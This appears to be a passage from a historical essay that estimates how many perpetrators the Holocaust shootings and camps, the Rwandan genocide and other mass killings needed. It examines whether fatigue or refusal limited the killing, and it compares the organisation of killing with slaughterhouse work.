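Strain was also not what limited the killing in 1941. The largest massacres of that year were shootings carried out after the July report, while commanders were still breaking down, and no operation is known to have stopped because the shooters refused to go on. Without gas, the SS would have had to find more shooters, as it did when it recruited auxiliaries. It is harder to judge whether the SS could have shot the 1.7 million Jews it murdered in Operation Reinhard, because many more of them lived in large cities,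 close to German civilians and railways. Keeping the shootings secret and burying the bodies might have caused as much difficulty as the strain on the shooters.

The gas vans the SS introduced to relieve the shooters were a minor expense for a state at war. Beer counts six small vans in the first series and thirty large ones on order by the end of 1941.

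## How many killers large operations needed

Refusal and illness among shooters do little to hinder an operation that needs few of them. In the formula for killing capacity, the number needed depends mostly on r, the number of people each participant kills per day. If r is high, N can be small, and almost any army or police force contains a few men willing to kill. Perpetrators' reports and statements are detailed enough to estimate rough ratios of killers to victims in several large operations, though the ratios depend heavily on who counts as a killer.

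### Einsatzgruppe D

In an affidavit that Klee and colleagues reprint, Ohlendorf said that Einsatzgruppe D had 400 to 500 men and about 170 vehicles, and that it killed about 90,000 men, women and children in the year he commanded it. That is 180 to 225 deaths per member over the year, or about half a death per member per day.

Many members rarely or never fired. If each vehicle had one driver, drivers made up more than a third of the group, which also needed officers, interpreters and clerks. If only a quarter of the men, about 110, shot regularly, each would have killed about 800 people over the year, or just over two a day. If only a tenth did, each would have killed about 2,000, or between five and six a day. Both shares are guesses, but they show how few regular shooters could account for the total.

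The shootings themselves went much faster than these averages. Togel, a policeman from one of Ohlendorf's units, remembered a massacre of several hundred people, or even a thousand, on the road to Kakhovka in southern Ukraine. Ten men fired at a time, others relieved them often, and it took barely an afternoon. At that rate, the group could have killed its whole year's toll in 90 afternoons if 1,000 people died there, or in 300 afternoons if 300 died. Five squads working in different places would each have needed between 18 and 60 afternoons. Togel's estimate was rough and from memory, and he could not say how often he had taken his own turn. Even so, the group probably spent most of its days following the army, finding Jews and gathering them for the next shooting.

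High turnover would not have changed much. If each man had lasted only three months, Himmler would have needed 2,000 men to keep 500 posts filled for a year, a small fraction of the auxiliaries he had recruited by the end of 1941.

Ohlendorf's numbers could be too high or too low. He had no reason to exaggerate his crimes to a court, but commanders who wanted Himmler's praise had reason to inflate the totals they reported during the campaign. His figure of 400 to 500 men also leaves out the soldiers and local policemen who helped, so the ratio overstates how much killing Einsatzgruppe D could have done alone.

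### Babi Yar and Kamianets-Podilskyi

Witnesses to the massacre at Babi Yar disagreed about how many men were shooting. A lorry driver named Höfer, who had come to collect the victims' clothing, saw two marksmen, one at each end of the ravine. Kurt Werner, one of the shooters, described three groups of about twelve. In Russell's account, the men shot in groups of thirty, each group for an hour.

Höfer's figure of two marksmen cannot be right. Werner's unit set out at about six in the morning, and he thought the shooting that day went on until five or six in the evening. If the killers shot for twenty hours over the two days, they killed about 1,700 people an hour. Two marksmen would each have had to kill fourteen people a minute without stopping. Thirty would each have had to kill about one a minute, which is possible. Höfer admitted that he could not bear to look for long. He also described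 the ravine as 150 metres long, while Werner described it as 400, so Höfer may have seen only part of it. Werner was better placed to know, although he was one of the killers and might have preferred to remember many others shooting beside him.

The men took turns, so many more than thirty of them killed. If each shot for one hour in four, about 120 men did the shooting and killed an average of 280 people each. They relied on others to keep going. The report to Berlin names Sonderkommando 4a, the staff of Einsatzgruppe C and two police detachments, and Werner said that his whole unit except one guard went to the ravine. Ukrainians drove the victims past the places where they had to give up their belongings, policemen stood at the entrances to the ravine, and lorries took the clothes away. An account by Lev Ozerov, which Russell quotes, mentions an entire office with desks. Afterwards local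 civilians covered the bodies, and men of the unit spent days smoothing out stolen banknotes. If 1,000 people took part in all, there were 34 deaths per participant.

The German reports from Kiev also suggest that the number of shooters did not determine the toll. Einsatzgruppe C planned to kill at least 50,000 Jews in the city. It expected only 5,000 to 6,000 to answer the posters ordering them to report, but more than 30,000 came, and the men at the ravine killed them in two days. The toll fell short of the plan because fewer than 50,000 people came.

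A month earlier, at Kamianets-Podilskyi, Jeckeln had too few men of his own and called in other units. The army had complained that Jewish refugees from Hungary were hard to feed and might spread disease, and he had promised to kill them by 1 September. According to Russell, the killers shot 4,200 of their 23,600 victims on the first day and more than 11,000 on the second. At the pace of Babi Yar, about twenty men firing for ten hours could have killed the 11,000, so Jeckeln probably needed the extra units mainly to guard and escort the victims and to relieve the shooters. The shortage ended once those units arrived.

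### Counting everyone who helped

Einsatzkommando 3 has the most extreme ratio of deaths to killers of any shooting unit, and the most misleading. Counting only Jäger's eight to ten Germans gives at least 13,000 deaths for each of them. Adding a hypothetical 200 of their Lithuanian helpers lowers the ratio to about 620 per person. Including the people who found the victims and held them until the shooters arrived would lower it further.

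The unit reached 138,272 deaths by 1 February 1942, of which Russell says about 100,000 were women and children. It had done almost all of this killing in the first five months, and added no more than about 8,000 deaths in the next two. Fatigue among the killers might explain the slowdown, but so would a shortage of people left to kill. A separate massacre in Latvia suggests one reason why some Jews survived that winter. In November 1941 Himmler ordered Jeckeln to kill the 25,000 to 28,000 Jews in the Riga ghetto who could not do useful work. The Germans kept the others alive for the time being for their labour.

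The massacre at Józefów had the lowest ratio of victims to men because Trapp's battalion did nearly everything itself. The battalion had nearly 500 men and killed about 1,500 people, or about three per man. Trapp's men had to search houses for their victims, whereas at Babi Yar the victims came to the meeting place themselves.

The three camps of Operation Reinhard needed far fewer killers for each death than the shootings did. Between 20 and 35 SS men ran each camp, with about a hundred auxiliaries, mostly from Soviet Ukraine. Up to 1,000 Jewish prisoners at each camp did much of the physical work under threat of death. Of the roughly 1.5 million Jews who entered the camps, only 102 survived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At the peak of the Holocaust, Nazis murdered more than 14,000 Jews* (2019).

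| Operation | People counted | Number | Deaths per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einsatzgruppe D, one year | All members | 400–500 | 180–225 |
| Babi Yar, two days | Shooters, if each shot one hour in four | About 120 | About 280 |
| Babi Yar, two days | Everyone who helped, if 1,000 people | 1,000 | 34 |
| Józefów, one day | The whole battalion | Nearly 500 | 3 |
| Operation Reinhard camps | SS staff | 60–105 | 14,000–25,000 |
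| Operation Reinhard camps | SS staff and auxiliaries | 360–405 | 3,700–4,200 |
| Operation Reinhard camps | SS staff, auxiliaries and prisoners | Up to 3,400 | 440 or more |

The prisoners were victims themselves, and are counted in the last row only because the SS would otherwise have needed its own men for their work. The camps also depended on people who never entered them. Policemen emptied 393 towns and ghettos, railwaymen ran the trains, and officials drew up the timetables. If 10,000 such people took part, another invented number, the ratio falls to about 110 to 150 deaths per person, lower than Einsatzgruppe D's. Gas greatly reduced the number of men who had to kill, but the SS still had to find the victims and transport them.

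The SS had so few camp posts to fill that it did not need its staff to last. Keeping 105 SS posts filled across the three camps for all 21 months of the operation would have taken 735 men if each had lasted only three months. There were fewer posts to fill in practice, because the camps were not all open for the whole period.

### The summer and autumn of 1942

The camps were busiest in August, September and October 1942. Stone estimates that the Germans killed at least 1.32 million Jews in those three months, or 14,348 a day. They shot about 292,000 of them and gassed the rest. In The Conversation, he gives a rounder figure of 1.5 million in 100 days, or about 15,000 a day. The killers in Rwanda in 1994 averaged about 8,000 victims a day over a similar period.

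Stone took his deportation figures from a 1987 book by the historian Yitzhak Arad, who had listed about 500 transports from some 400 communities, with dates, destinations and numbers of victims. He then added deaths at Auschwitz and in mass shootings. Any error in Arad's count of people on each train would carry over into the daily rates. The steep rise and fall would still appear even if the errors were fairly large, because nearly half a million people died in each of the three months.

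The rise had causes other than the arrival of more killers. On 19 July Himmler ordered that nearly all Jews in occupied Poland should be dead by the end of the year, and a few days later Hitler ordered the operation sped up. Treblinka opened in late July, and an enlarged Sobibor reopened soon afterwards. The decline had a different cause. Stone concludes that the Germans were running out of victims, and the totals fit this. German officials had estimated the Jewish population of the area at about 2,284,000, according to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial. By December the Germans had killed 1.3 million people in the camps, as *Genetic and phylogeographic evidence for Jewish Holocaust victims* reports, and many thousands more while clearing the ghettos.

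Stone found that killing rates were exceptionally high again in 1944, when large numbers of Hungarian Jews began arriving at Auschwitz-Birkenau. This shows that the SS as a whole had not run out of people for the work, but staff at other camps may still have been exhausted when killing slowed in late 1942, because Auschwitz was a different camp with different staff.

The figures from Józefów can be used to estimate how many men the same killing would have needed without gas. At three deaths per man per day, killing 1.32 million people takes 440,000 days of work, or about 4,800 men working every day for 92 days. If each man could stand only one such day a week, the Germans would have needed about 33,500 men, roughly a ninth of the auxiliaries they had by January 1943. The estimate leaves out travel between the towns and assumes that people in Warsaw would have been as easy to trap as people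 in a village. Still, a shortage of willing men does not seem to be what stopped the Germans from shooting them all.

### The Polish prisoners at Kalinin

The NKVD's murder of Polish prisoners in 1940 is a rare case in which the number of killers limited the pace. At Kalinin, Blokhin's team found 300 people a night too many and reduced the number to about 250. Killing 6,300 prisoners would take about 25 nights at that rate instead of 21, so the team's limit delayed the NKVD by about four nights and saved nobody. Tokarev did not say that the men were tired or unwilling. The team was small and had to work in secret and in the dark.

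If the 125 people whom Beria rewarded had carried out all 22,000 killings, each would have killed 176 people on average, close to Ohlendorf's ratio. The list of rewards probably left out guards, railwaymen and clerks, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The NKVD was also already holding its victims in prison camps when the operation began, which saved it most of the work that occupied the police in Poland.

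### Mueller's small bands

The political scientist John Mueller, in *The Banality of “Ethnic War”* (2000), argued that small groups also did most of the killing in the wars in Croatia and Bosnia and in the Rwandan genocide. He rejected the common idea that whole peoples had turned on one another. In his account, politicians recruited criminals, football hooligans and released prisoners, who terrorised a mostly bewildered population.

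Politicians needed such men because the Yugoslav army largely collapsed early in the war. Only half of Serbia's reservists obeyed the call-up, and in Belgrade only 15% did. At least 150,000 young men emigrated or went into hiding, and in one city only two of an expected 2,000 to 3,000 volunteers appeared. Soldiers who did go often mutinied or deserted. A Serbian general admitted that poor recruitment and desertion had forced Belgrade to change its plans.

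None of the German cases involved refusal and defection on nearly this scale. But many of these men were refusing to fight a war outside Serbia, and fear of dying explains that as well as reluctance to kill civilians does. Willing killers were scarce in the army, so the politicians also recruited other men, including some from prisons. A United Nations commission counted 83 paramilitary groups in Croatia and Bosnia, with 36,000 to 66,000 members, and many of them took their pay in loot. The Serbian journalist Miloš Vasić estimated that these units were about 80% common criminals and 20% fanatical nationalists.

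According to Mueller, Milan Lukić and some fifteen armed companions forced 14,500 Muslims to leave Višegrad, and five or six men controlled Teslić. Arkan, a bank robber who led one of the most feared Serbian groups, had a core of 200 men and perhaps 500 to 1,000 in all.

These examples show how few men it takes to drive people out, which is easier than killing them all. Most of Višegrad's Muslims could flee, and in some villages the rumour that Arkan was coming was enough to make the non-Serbs leave. To kill 14,500 people, Lukić's band would first have had to stop them from leaving. The bands also had help, since the army provided general order and heavier weapons, and local policemen often cooperated. Counting only Lukić and his companions leaves out these helpers, a little like counting only Jäger's Germans. Mueller himself calls the 1995 Srebrenica massacre a partial exception, because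 thousands of captured men were killed there in an orderly way, apparently by the regular army.

Mueller suggested that about 50,000 committed killers could have carried out the Rwandan genocide. If each had killed one person a week for 100 days, more than 700,000 people would have died. These men would have been about 2% of male Hutus over thirteen. He thought as many as 200,000 people might have taken part, including those who manned roadblocks or pointed out where Tutsi lived.

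The arithmetic shows only that 50,000 people could have killed that many. Mueller based the figure of 50,000 on the size of the army and the militias, the number of people in prison and some loose estimates by human rights groups. Other estimates of participation are much higher. One killing a week per person is also very slow compared with Babi Yar, so fewer than 50,000 could have done it if they could have reached the victims. But many Tutsi were hiding among neighbours, and the killers had to find them house by house.

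Mueller thought the bands of drunken looters had little discipline or courage, and he concluded from their small numbers that a well-organised army could have driven them off fairly easily. If he is right, a small number of killers can murder or expel a great many people, but their operation is vulnerable to anyone prepared to fight them.

### What ran short

In most of these operations a few hundred people did the killing, or could have done it. Killers came closest to being scarce in the Yugoslav war, but even there they could be replaced. There is evidence that some killers in the German campaigns were willing to go further than their leaders wanted. On the evening of 29 November 1941 a train with 1,000 Jews from Berlin reached Riga, where the SS had planned to house them in the ghetto. Jeckeln had them shot the next morning on his own initiative, although another SS officer objected.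 Himmler's order not to shoot them arrived too late. A commander short of shooters would have been unlikely to add another 1,000 victims to that day's killings.

Several other things ran short at different times and places:

- **Victims within reach.** This shortage slowed the killing in Poland and kept the toll in Kiev below the plan. The Jews of Hungary lived beyond the reach of the camps until 1944.
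- **Transport.** The army had first claim on the railways in the occupied Soviet Union, so the planned camp at Mogilev depended on waterways that proved too badly damaged. In the Lublin district, the closed line to Sobibor delayed deportations.
- **Control of territory.** The Einsatzgruppen could kill only where the German army had already advanced, and in Rwanda the killing ended when the Tutsi forces defeated the regime.
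- **Permission.** The SS held back, for a time, from killing most of the deported German Jews and the local Jews whose labour it wanted.

Frozen ground stopped some shootings in the first winter, but Russell points out that Jäger and Jeckeln still carried out massacres that winter. This weakens frozen ground as an explanation, since a determined commander could get round the problem, at least near some cities.

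Speed also helped the killers, which the ratios do not capture. Stone argues that the massacre of 1942 was nearly over before its victims had time to organise resistance. If a shortage of killers had stretched the killing over several years, more people might have escaped or fought back, and the Red Army might have reached some of them. Reluctance could therefore have saved lives by slowing the killing, even without stopping it. But the calculations above suggest that tens of thousands of men would have had to refuse or collapse to slow it that much.

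Large operations needed many more people to round up, guard and transport the victims than to shoot them, so refusal by these helpers might have disrupted the killing more than refusal by the shooters. But the helpers' work was much easier to bear. A railwayman who ran a train to Treblinka never had to see what happened there, and a policeman who guarded a street at Józefów could tell himself that he had killed no one.

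## Genocides with mass participation

In occupied Poland, trains carried the victims to death camps, each run by a few dozen SS men. Rwanda had no such camps in 1994, and the organisers of the genocide got a large part of the rural population to hunt for victims and kill them on the spot, often with machetes and clubs. Such wide participation would be surprising if willing killers were scarce.

Rwanda's government, dominated by the Hutu majority, had been fighting the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel force, since 1990. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down President Juvénal Habyarimana's plane. Hutu extremists then seized power and set out to kill the whole Tutsi minority, along with Hutu who opposed them. The killing lasted about 100 days, until the RPF won the war. At least 500,000 people died, and many accounts give 800,000. Scholars still disagree about the toll, as Verpoorten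 explains in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*

### How many people took part

Some Rwandan officials claimed there were three million perpetrators, roughly the entire adult Hutu population, while some scholars thought there were only tens of thousands. Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, tried to calculate the number. He counted anyone who took part in an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, including people who joined a group but struck nobody. He did not count people who only looted.

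In 2002 Straus interviewed 210 prisoners who had confessed and were serving their sentences. He asked how many people had been in their attack and how many localities they had come from. The average was 22 people from each cellule, the smallest unit of local government. Genocide occurred in about 5,852 cellules, which gives 128,744 people. Straus then added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen, raised the average to between 30 and 35 because different people joined in on different days, and lowered it for places with few Tutsi or an early RPF victory. This gave a total of 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14% to 17% of Hutu men aged 18 to 54. Raising the average from 22 accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the total, and Straus admitted that he knew no systematic way to calculate the increase.

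Rwanda's community courts, known as gacaca, later produced a much larger record. Elected councils heard the cases while residents accused one another, testified and defended themselves (Chakravarti 2018, *The Case of Gacaca*). Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023), in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, matched the records of about 1.6 million trials to individuals. They estimated that between 847,233 and 888,307 people took part. More than 600,000 of them were guilty only of property crimes, and between 229,069 and 234,155 were guilty of violence, which is not far above Straus's range.

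Courts that rely on neighbours' accusations will convict some innocent people and miss some guilty ones. But a count of convictions and a calculation from group sizes have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement is reassuring. Other scholars have estimated higher numbers of violent participants, including the political scientist Omar McDoom, who put the number at 423,000 in 2021.

| Who is counted | People | Deaths per person if 500,000 died | Deaths per person if 800,000 died |
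|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrators, by Straus's estimate | 175,000–210,000 | 2.4–2.9 | 3.8–4.6 |
| People guilty of violence in gacaca | 229,069–234,155 | 2.1–2.2 | 3.4–3.5 |
| Violent participants, 2021 estimate | 423,000 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Everyone guilty in gacaca, including looters | 847,233–888,307 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With 200,000 perpetrators and 500,000 deaths, the Rwandan genocide averaged one death per perpetrator every 40 days, compared with about one every two days for Einsatzgruppe D. In the formula for killing capacity, N × p was so large in Rwanda that r could be tiny, and fatigue would have had to be extreme to lower the toll.

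These averages don't describe what a typical participant did. Human Rights Watch cautions that no simple formula can relate killers to victims, since a crowd might kill one person together. One soldier with grenades, by contrast, could kill many people in a church. Straus's prisoners admitted to killing an average of 0.7 people each, and he used this figure to show how uneven the killing probably was. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they killed about 126,000 people. The other 20,000 killers, who were soldiers, militiamen and zealots, would have killed the remaining 374,000 victims (75%), or about 19 people each.

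The prisoners may have underreported their killings. If ordinary participants killed 1.5 people each, the 20,000 would have killed 46% of the victims instead of 75%, which is still a large share for a tenth of the perpetrators. Violence appears less concentrated in the gacaca records, where 11% of the people guilty of violence committed a quarter of the violent crimes. But those records count crimes, and a single crime could have many victims.

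### Who joined in

Mueller thought that thugs and militias did most of the killing in Rwanda, and Straus's illustration partly supports him. But the larger group of participants does not fit Mueller's account. Nearly 90% of those in the gacaca records were men, and their median age was 34. Census figures suggest most were married (Grabmeier, 2022, *Research shows middle-aged men led the violence in 1994 genocide in Rwanda*). Criminologists would expect violent offenders to be younger and have fewer social ties.

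*Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?* (McDoom 2013) maps the homes of all 3,426 residents of one Rwandan community. Participants tended to be middle-aged men with wives and children. A man was more likely to take part if many of his neighbours did, or if other members of his household did. McDoom attributes this to social influence, since people who live close together talk and press one another to join in or stay out. Organisers may also have recruited house by house, which would produce the same clusters on the map even if neighbours did not influence one another.

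*Antisocial capital*, an analysis of the social networks of participants in the Rwandan genocide, found that they knew more people than non-participants did, and in particular more other participants. Ties to family and neighbours strongly predicted participation, while ties to people who stayed out made no significant difference. This bears on whether refusal can spread through a group until it stops the killing. In Rwanda, participation seems to have spread from person to person more readily than refusal, perhaps because men went out to kill in groups while those who stayed out had reason to keep quiet.

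About four out of five Hutu men committed no violence in the Rwandan genocide, even by McDoom's count. Science News quotes him asking why, and he treats this as evidence against the view that any ordinary man would have killed in that situation. But these men did not necessarily all refuse, because many may never have been pressured to take part.

### Routine and tiredness at Nyamata

The best evidence about fatigue comes from ten imprisoned men whom the French journalist Jean Hatzfeld interviewed for *Machete Season*. They were friends, most of them farmers, from the Nyamata district, where killers murdered about 50,000 of the 59,000 Tutsi in roughly six weeks.

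Rwandan Stories' *Encounters with conflict and peace* reprints some of the killers' descriptions of a normal day. One man, Pio, said they got up at six and ate grilled meat to prepare for all the running. They met at a football field to receive orders, waded into the marshes where the Tutsi were hiding, and looted on the way home. Another man, Elie, said they "got no time off, especially not Sundays", according to Salon's *Conversations with mass murderers* (2005).

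The killers did get tired. Ignace called the killing draining and often disgusting, and Pio complained that young militiamen who arrived by car to lead bigger operations "ran us ragged". But this tiredness came from spending the day chasing people through mud, and it didn't keep the men at home. Leopord, a local leader, explained that a man too tired to loot could send his wife, so he might lose some plunder but still go out to kill. Pio said nobody asked for even half a day off to clear his field.

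Killing was hard work, but so was farming, which paid much less. The men brought home sheet metal, cattle, beer and radios, and Leopord acquired a large plot of land. Ignace thought killing was especially worthwhile for people with poor soil. German organisers had used schnapps, bonuses and evening gatherings to keep their men going. At Nyamata, much of the incentive came from the victims' property, which cost the organisers little.

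These accounts come from ten friends in prison, far too few to represent some 200,000 perpetrators. The Nation's *Willing Executioners*, a review of the book, notes that they tended to play down their own part and blame others. This makes their admissions of profit and enjoyment more credible, since both made them look worse. They could still have exaggerated how easy the killing was, and they had fled and been imprisoned together, which gave them plenty of time to settle on a common story.

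### People who killed, stopped and rescued

Killers and refusers are hard to separate in Rwanda, because the same person might kill at one time and refuse at another. Luft (2015), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of Action at the Micro Level of Genocide*, examined interviews with 31 Hutu and checked them against human rights reports and trial transcripts. She found people who killed on some days, held back on others, and sometimes saved a Tutsi.

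A man called Olivier killed as a member of the militia but pointed a Tutsi boy, his neighbour, towards a safe path. He explained that he had been alone when they met and that it was hard to save anyone when he was in a big group. Two of the men whom Straus interviewed had asked the authorities to spare relatives or friends, and in return the authorities made them join attacks on other Tutsi. Their reluctance saved particular people, but the organisers used it to get them to kill others.

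Money also helped people avoid killing. Several of Hatzfeld's interviewees said a man caught staying away had to pay a fine, usually about 2,000 Rwandan francs (roughly ten dollars). A wealthy man called Fréderic, whom the political scientist Lee Ann Fujii interviewed, paid a local organiser 7,000 francs to leave him alone. Poor farmers could not easily do this. Luft concludes that poverty may draw people into violence partly because they cannot afford to refuse.

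Luft does not discuss it, but the fines also suggest that the organisers did not badly need every man, since they let men go for ten dollars. The fines may have been meant mainly to frighten others into turning up, but even so, the organisers were evidently prepared to lose the men who paid.

Killers became less likely to stop as the killing continued. Jean-Baptiste, whose wife was a Tutsi, said that a crowd made him strike a man to save her life, and that he jumped back when he saw the blood. Later, he said, the killers needed neither fines nor orders. Another killer, who had a Tutsi aunt and sister-in-law, said that people grew used to it. Luft argues that contempt for the victims was largely a result of killing them, whereas many scholars treat it as a precondition. If so, an organiser only had to get men started, because even those who were horrified on the first day could become reliable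 killers within weeks.

Luft's small sample includes Hatzfeld's ten men, so her evidence on habituation partly repeats his. Men who adapted to killing may also be more willing to talk about it than men who killed once and never got over it. Her evidence that individuals changed their conduct is stronger, because a few clear cases are enough to show that some did.

### Army organisation in Indonesia

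In October 1965 the Indonesian army, under General Suharto, blamed the Communist Party for murdering six army generals. Over the following months the army and civilian groups killed about half a million people, most of them real or supposed members of the party and its affiliates. People have often described the killings as a popular frenzy. PBS's *Worse Than War*, an extract from a book by Daniel Goldhagen, quotes an account in which whole villages in Bali, including children, hunted communists "by communal consent".

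Two historians have challenged that picture. Geoffrey Robinson argues in *The Killing Season* (2018) that the timing and scale of the killing varied between regions depending on what the local army command wanted and could do. In Aceh, where the commander moved quickly, the killing began in early October. Mass killing in Bali began about two months later. West Java, where the commander did not encourage massacres, had relatively few deaths despite its large population. Spontaneous hatred would not explain these differences well, since party members were equally exposed everywhere once the army had turned on them.

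Jess Melvin's *The Army and the Indonesian Genocide* (2018) uses the army's own records from Aceh to show that commanders ordered the annihilation of the communist movement and mobilised civilians to help. The army supported militias and death squads, and in many places soldiers handed over prisoners for civilians to kill. Anwar Congo, the killer who retched on a rooftop in *The Act of Killing*, belonged to one of these civilian groups.

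Indonesian army records can show who gave orders, but they are less useful for showing what the civilians felt. Many had real grievances, over land or religion for example, and some would have joined with little prompting. Indonesia never held trials like Rwanda's gacaca, so there are no court records from which to count the killers or work out how many people each killed. The regional pattern does suggest that the army could find many civilians to do the killing once it wanted them, and that few began in earnest before then.

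### El Fasher

The force that carried out the killings at El Fasher, in Sudan's Darfur region, had already been at war for years. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that grew out of Darfur's Janjaweed militias, captured the city in late October 2025 after a long siege. UN investigators have found that its fighters then killed civilians on a large scale, including people trying to flee, and singled out the Zaghawa and other non-Arab groups.

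These findings cover the victims and the force responsible, but not how many of its fighters killed or whether any refused. El Fasher is therefore poor evidence about participation rates, though it does show that a commander who already has thousands of armed men does not need to recruit the victims' neighbours the way Rwanda's organisers did. Fighters who could not stand attacks on civilians had also had years to leave, so those who remained may have been more willing to take part.

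### Was participation coerced?

The 200,000 participants in the Rwandan genocide were not necessarily all willing killers. Straus came to emphasize fear and intimidation among Hutu as the main drivers of the violence, with ethnic hatred less important. According to a review of his book *The Order of Genocide* (2006), which grew out of his interviews, the war and the president's assassination motivated local instigators, while most participants were more afraid of what other Hutu would do to them. Nearly 70% of the perpetrators he interviewed had a Tutsi relative.

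Some people were threatened with death. One man told Straus that the local mayor had ordered him to behead his brother, who had taken food to Tutsi refugees in a church. He said a reservist held a gun to his head until he obeyed. No German policeman at Józefów faced a comparable threat. Human rights investigators also found that Hutu who hid Tutsi risked fines, beatings, rape and death.

For *Listening to the Perpetrators of Genocide*, Caspar (2024) interviewed 55 convicted men in Rwanda in 2021 who had been released from prison. She analysed 49 of the interviews, leaving out five men who insisted they were innocent and one who was always drunk. She also interviewed former members of the Khmer Rouge regime in Cambodia. Most respondents in the two countries said they had been following orders, and some also mentioned fear for their lives. These interviews took place decades after the events,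 and obedience is an easier motive to admit than greed or hatred.

Straus thought his interviewees were especially likely to lie about their motives but had little reason to lie about the size of a group. His sample also left out active soldiers and most of the worst killers, many of whom were dead, abroad or awaiting trial elsewhere, so it would overstate the share of reluctant participants.

Goldhagen draws the opposite conclusion and thinks perpetrators in Rwanda and elsewhere were obviously willing. But killers who were eager by the fortieth day may have been reluctant at first. Even reviewers of the same ten interviews disagree. Salon's reviewer wrote that Hatzfeld's men did not claim to have been forced, though they had feared the consequences of staying out. The Nation's reviewer wrote that they often described a choice between killing and being killed, but thought this was true only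 until they began to profit. The Nation's account fits Jean-Baptiste's testimony better and allows for people who started out of fear and continued for gain.

Evidence of coercion weakens any claim that most Rwandans wanted to kill. It gives less support to the claim that reluctance limited the genocide, because reluctant people still killed when threatened. Coerced men also added to the death toll in ways other than killing. They searched fields, stood at roadblocks and knew which families were Tutsi, which left victims fewer places to hide. If all of these men had refused, the 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots in Straus's illustration could still have killed 500,000 people at a rate of one each every four days, but they would have had difficulty finding their victims.

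Coercion still needed people to apply it, and to that extent the number of willing killers mattered. LSE's *Social networks and close quarters* reports McDoom's finding that violence began early even in some places where local officials opposed it, which he took as a sign of pressure from below. Yet E-International Relations, reviewing his later book, quotes his conclusion that the killing became nationwide only after extremists had captured the central government. Some places had enough volunteers to start killing on their own, while others did not start until someone came and forced them to.

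Butare, in the south, was one of the places where the massacres started late. For about two weeks its prefect kept the peace, and Tutsi fled there for safety. Then the extremists removed and later killed him, brought in outsiders to begin the massacres, and attacked Hutu who resisted. Many people who had held back joined in. In Straus's interviews, Butare had the largest average group size of any rural prefecture, at 38 people per cellule, though he warned that he had few observations for each prefecture. If the figure is even roughly right, two weeks of widespread reluctance did little to reduce participation once the threats began.

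The commune of Giti, in the north, had no group massacres, and most of its Tutsi survived. Its mayor opposed the killing and travelled around to prevent attacks, and extremists from outside never took control. He admitted that violence could have broken out if they had come. The RPF captured Giti quickly, so nobody knows whether his opposition would have lasted at least as long as Butare's did.

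## Slaughterhouse work as a comparison

The killers of Nyamata said they got used to the work within weeks, but they were recalling it years later in prison. Slaughterhouse workers kill every working day, sometimes for years, and researchers can question them while they are still doing it. Slaughterhouses are also by far the largest system of routine killing. Slade and Alleyne (2021), in *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment*, report that slaughterhouses kill more than 70 billion animals a year. Most of these are chickens, and the total leaves out fish. The current figure is probably higher, since Torella (2025), in *This overlooked cause of PTSD is only going to get worse*, reports that the industry keeps building slaughterhouses to meet growing demand for meat.

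The comparison concerns how people organise and endure killing. It does not depend on whether killing animals for food is wrong.

### One animal every twelve seconds

The political scientist Timothy Pachirat spent five months working undercover in a beef slaughterhouse on the American Great Plains for his book *Every Twelve Seconds*. He hung livers in the cooler, drove cattle through the chutes and checked food safety. The plant killed 2,500 cattle a day, or one every twelve seconds, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online.

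Only four of the slaughterhouse's more than 800 workers did the killing. Allegra Laboratory's review of *Every Twelve Seconds* describes how they divided the work. A "knocker" shot a steel bolt into each animal's forehead, for nine to ten hours a day. An "indexer" spaced the animals out on an overhead rail, and a "presticker" and a "sticker" cut their necks so that they bled to death. The plant killed about three cattle a day for each employee, the same ratio as the police battalion's at Józefów, but 625 a day for each of the four killers.

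Walls separated most employees from the kill floor, and even there few people saw a living animal. The Nation's *The Flesh Underneath* quotes Pachirat's conclusion that the layout and the division of labour served to "segregate and quarantine the killing". Because the knocker and the sticker stood in different places, there was no single spot where the animals died. The knocker could tell himself that he had only stunned the animal, and the sticker that it was already unconscious.

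Pachirat found that workers in the other 120 jobs on the kill floor regarded the knocker as the only killer. When he said he wanted to learn the job, a co-worker warned him that it would "mess you up" and that knockers had to see a psychologist every three months. Pachirat doesn't confirm the psychologist visits, but the rumour shows how the others saw the work.

Department names can also hide the killing. In *6 Months Inside One of America's Most Dangerous Industries*, a writer who got a job at another American meat plant reports that the company called its kill floor "harvesting" and the department that cut up the carcasses "fabrication".

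Pachirat's plant may not be typical. A reviewer of his *Every Twelve Seconds* wrote in Times Higher Education that in 2004 the plant had a reputation for cruelty to cattle and bad management, and that well-run slaughter can be calm. But the plant's speed was not unusual. *Prevalence of serious psychological distress among slaughterhouse workers* (Leibler et al., 2017) reports that American beef plants can process more than 360 cattle an hour, or more than one every ten seconds.

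In the formula for killing capacity, the line fixes r, the number each participant kills per day, as long as somebody stands at every post. A knocker who slows down holds up everyone after him, so his supervisors notice at once, whereas a policeman in a firing squad could take his time, miss on purpose or hang about by the trucks. For the same reason, four people can stop a plant of 800, but only until someone takes over from them. One study that Slade and Alleyne reviewed, based on nine weeks inside an American plant, found that workers sabotaged their own or each other's work to relieve the monotony and feel less like parts of a machine.

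### Distress among the workers

Victor and Barnard (2016), in *Slaughtering for a living*, interviewed nearly all of the fifteen men who worked on the slaughter floor of a South African plant that could process 2,000 cattle a day. The men remembered shaking when they first killed, and all had frequent bad dreams in the early months. One dreamed that a cow he had stunned asked why he was killing it.

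Most of them said the feelings faded. One man had wanted to close his eyes and run away at his first kill, but could now climb into a pen, shoot a cow and feel nothing. This sounds like habituation, but it had harmful effects. Some men drank heavily or smoked cannabis, and some described beating their wives or girlfriends. One said that nobody should do the shooting for more than six months, because after that a man could turn on other people. He also admitted cutting himself on purpose to get about a month of lighter work.

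These men were still in the job, so the study missed anyone who had quit because he could not stand it. One of the researchers worked in the plant's personnel department and had found the slaughter floor horrifying, which may have affected what the men told her and what she noticed. With so few interviews, the study can describe how distress develops but not how common it is.

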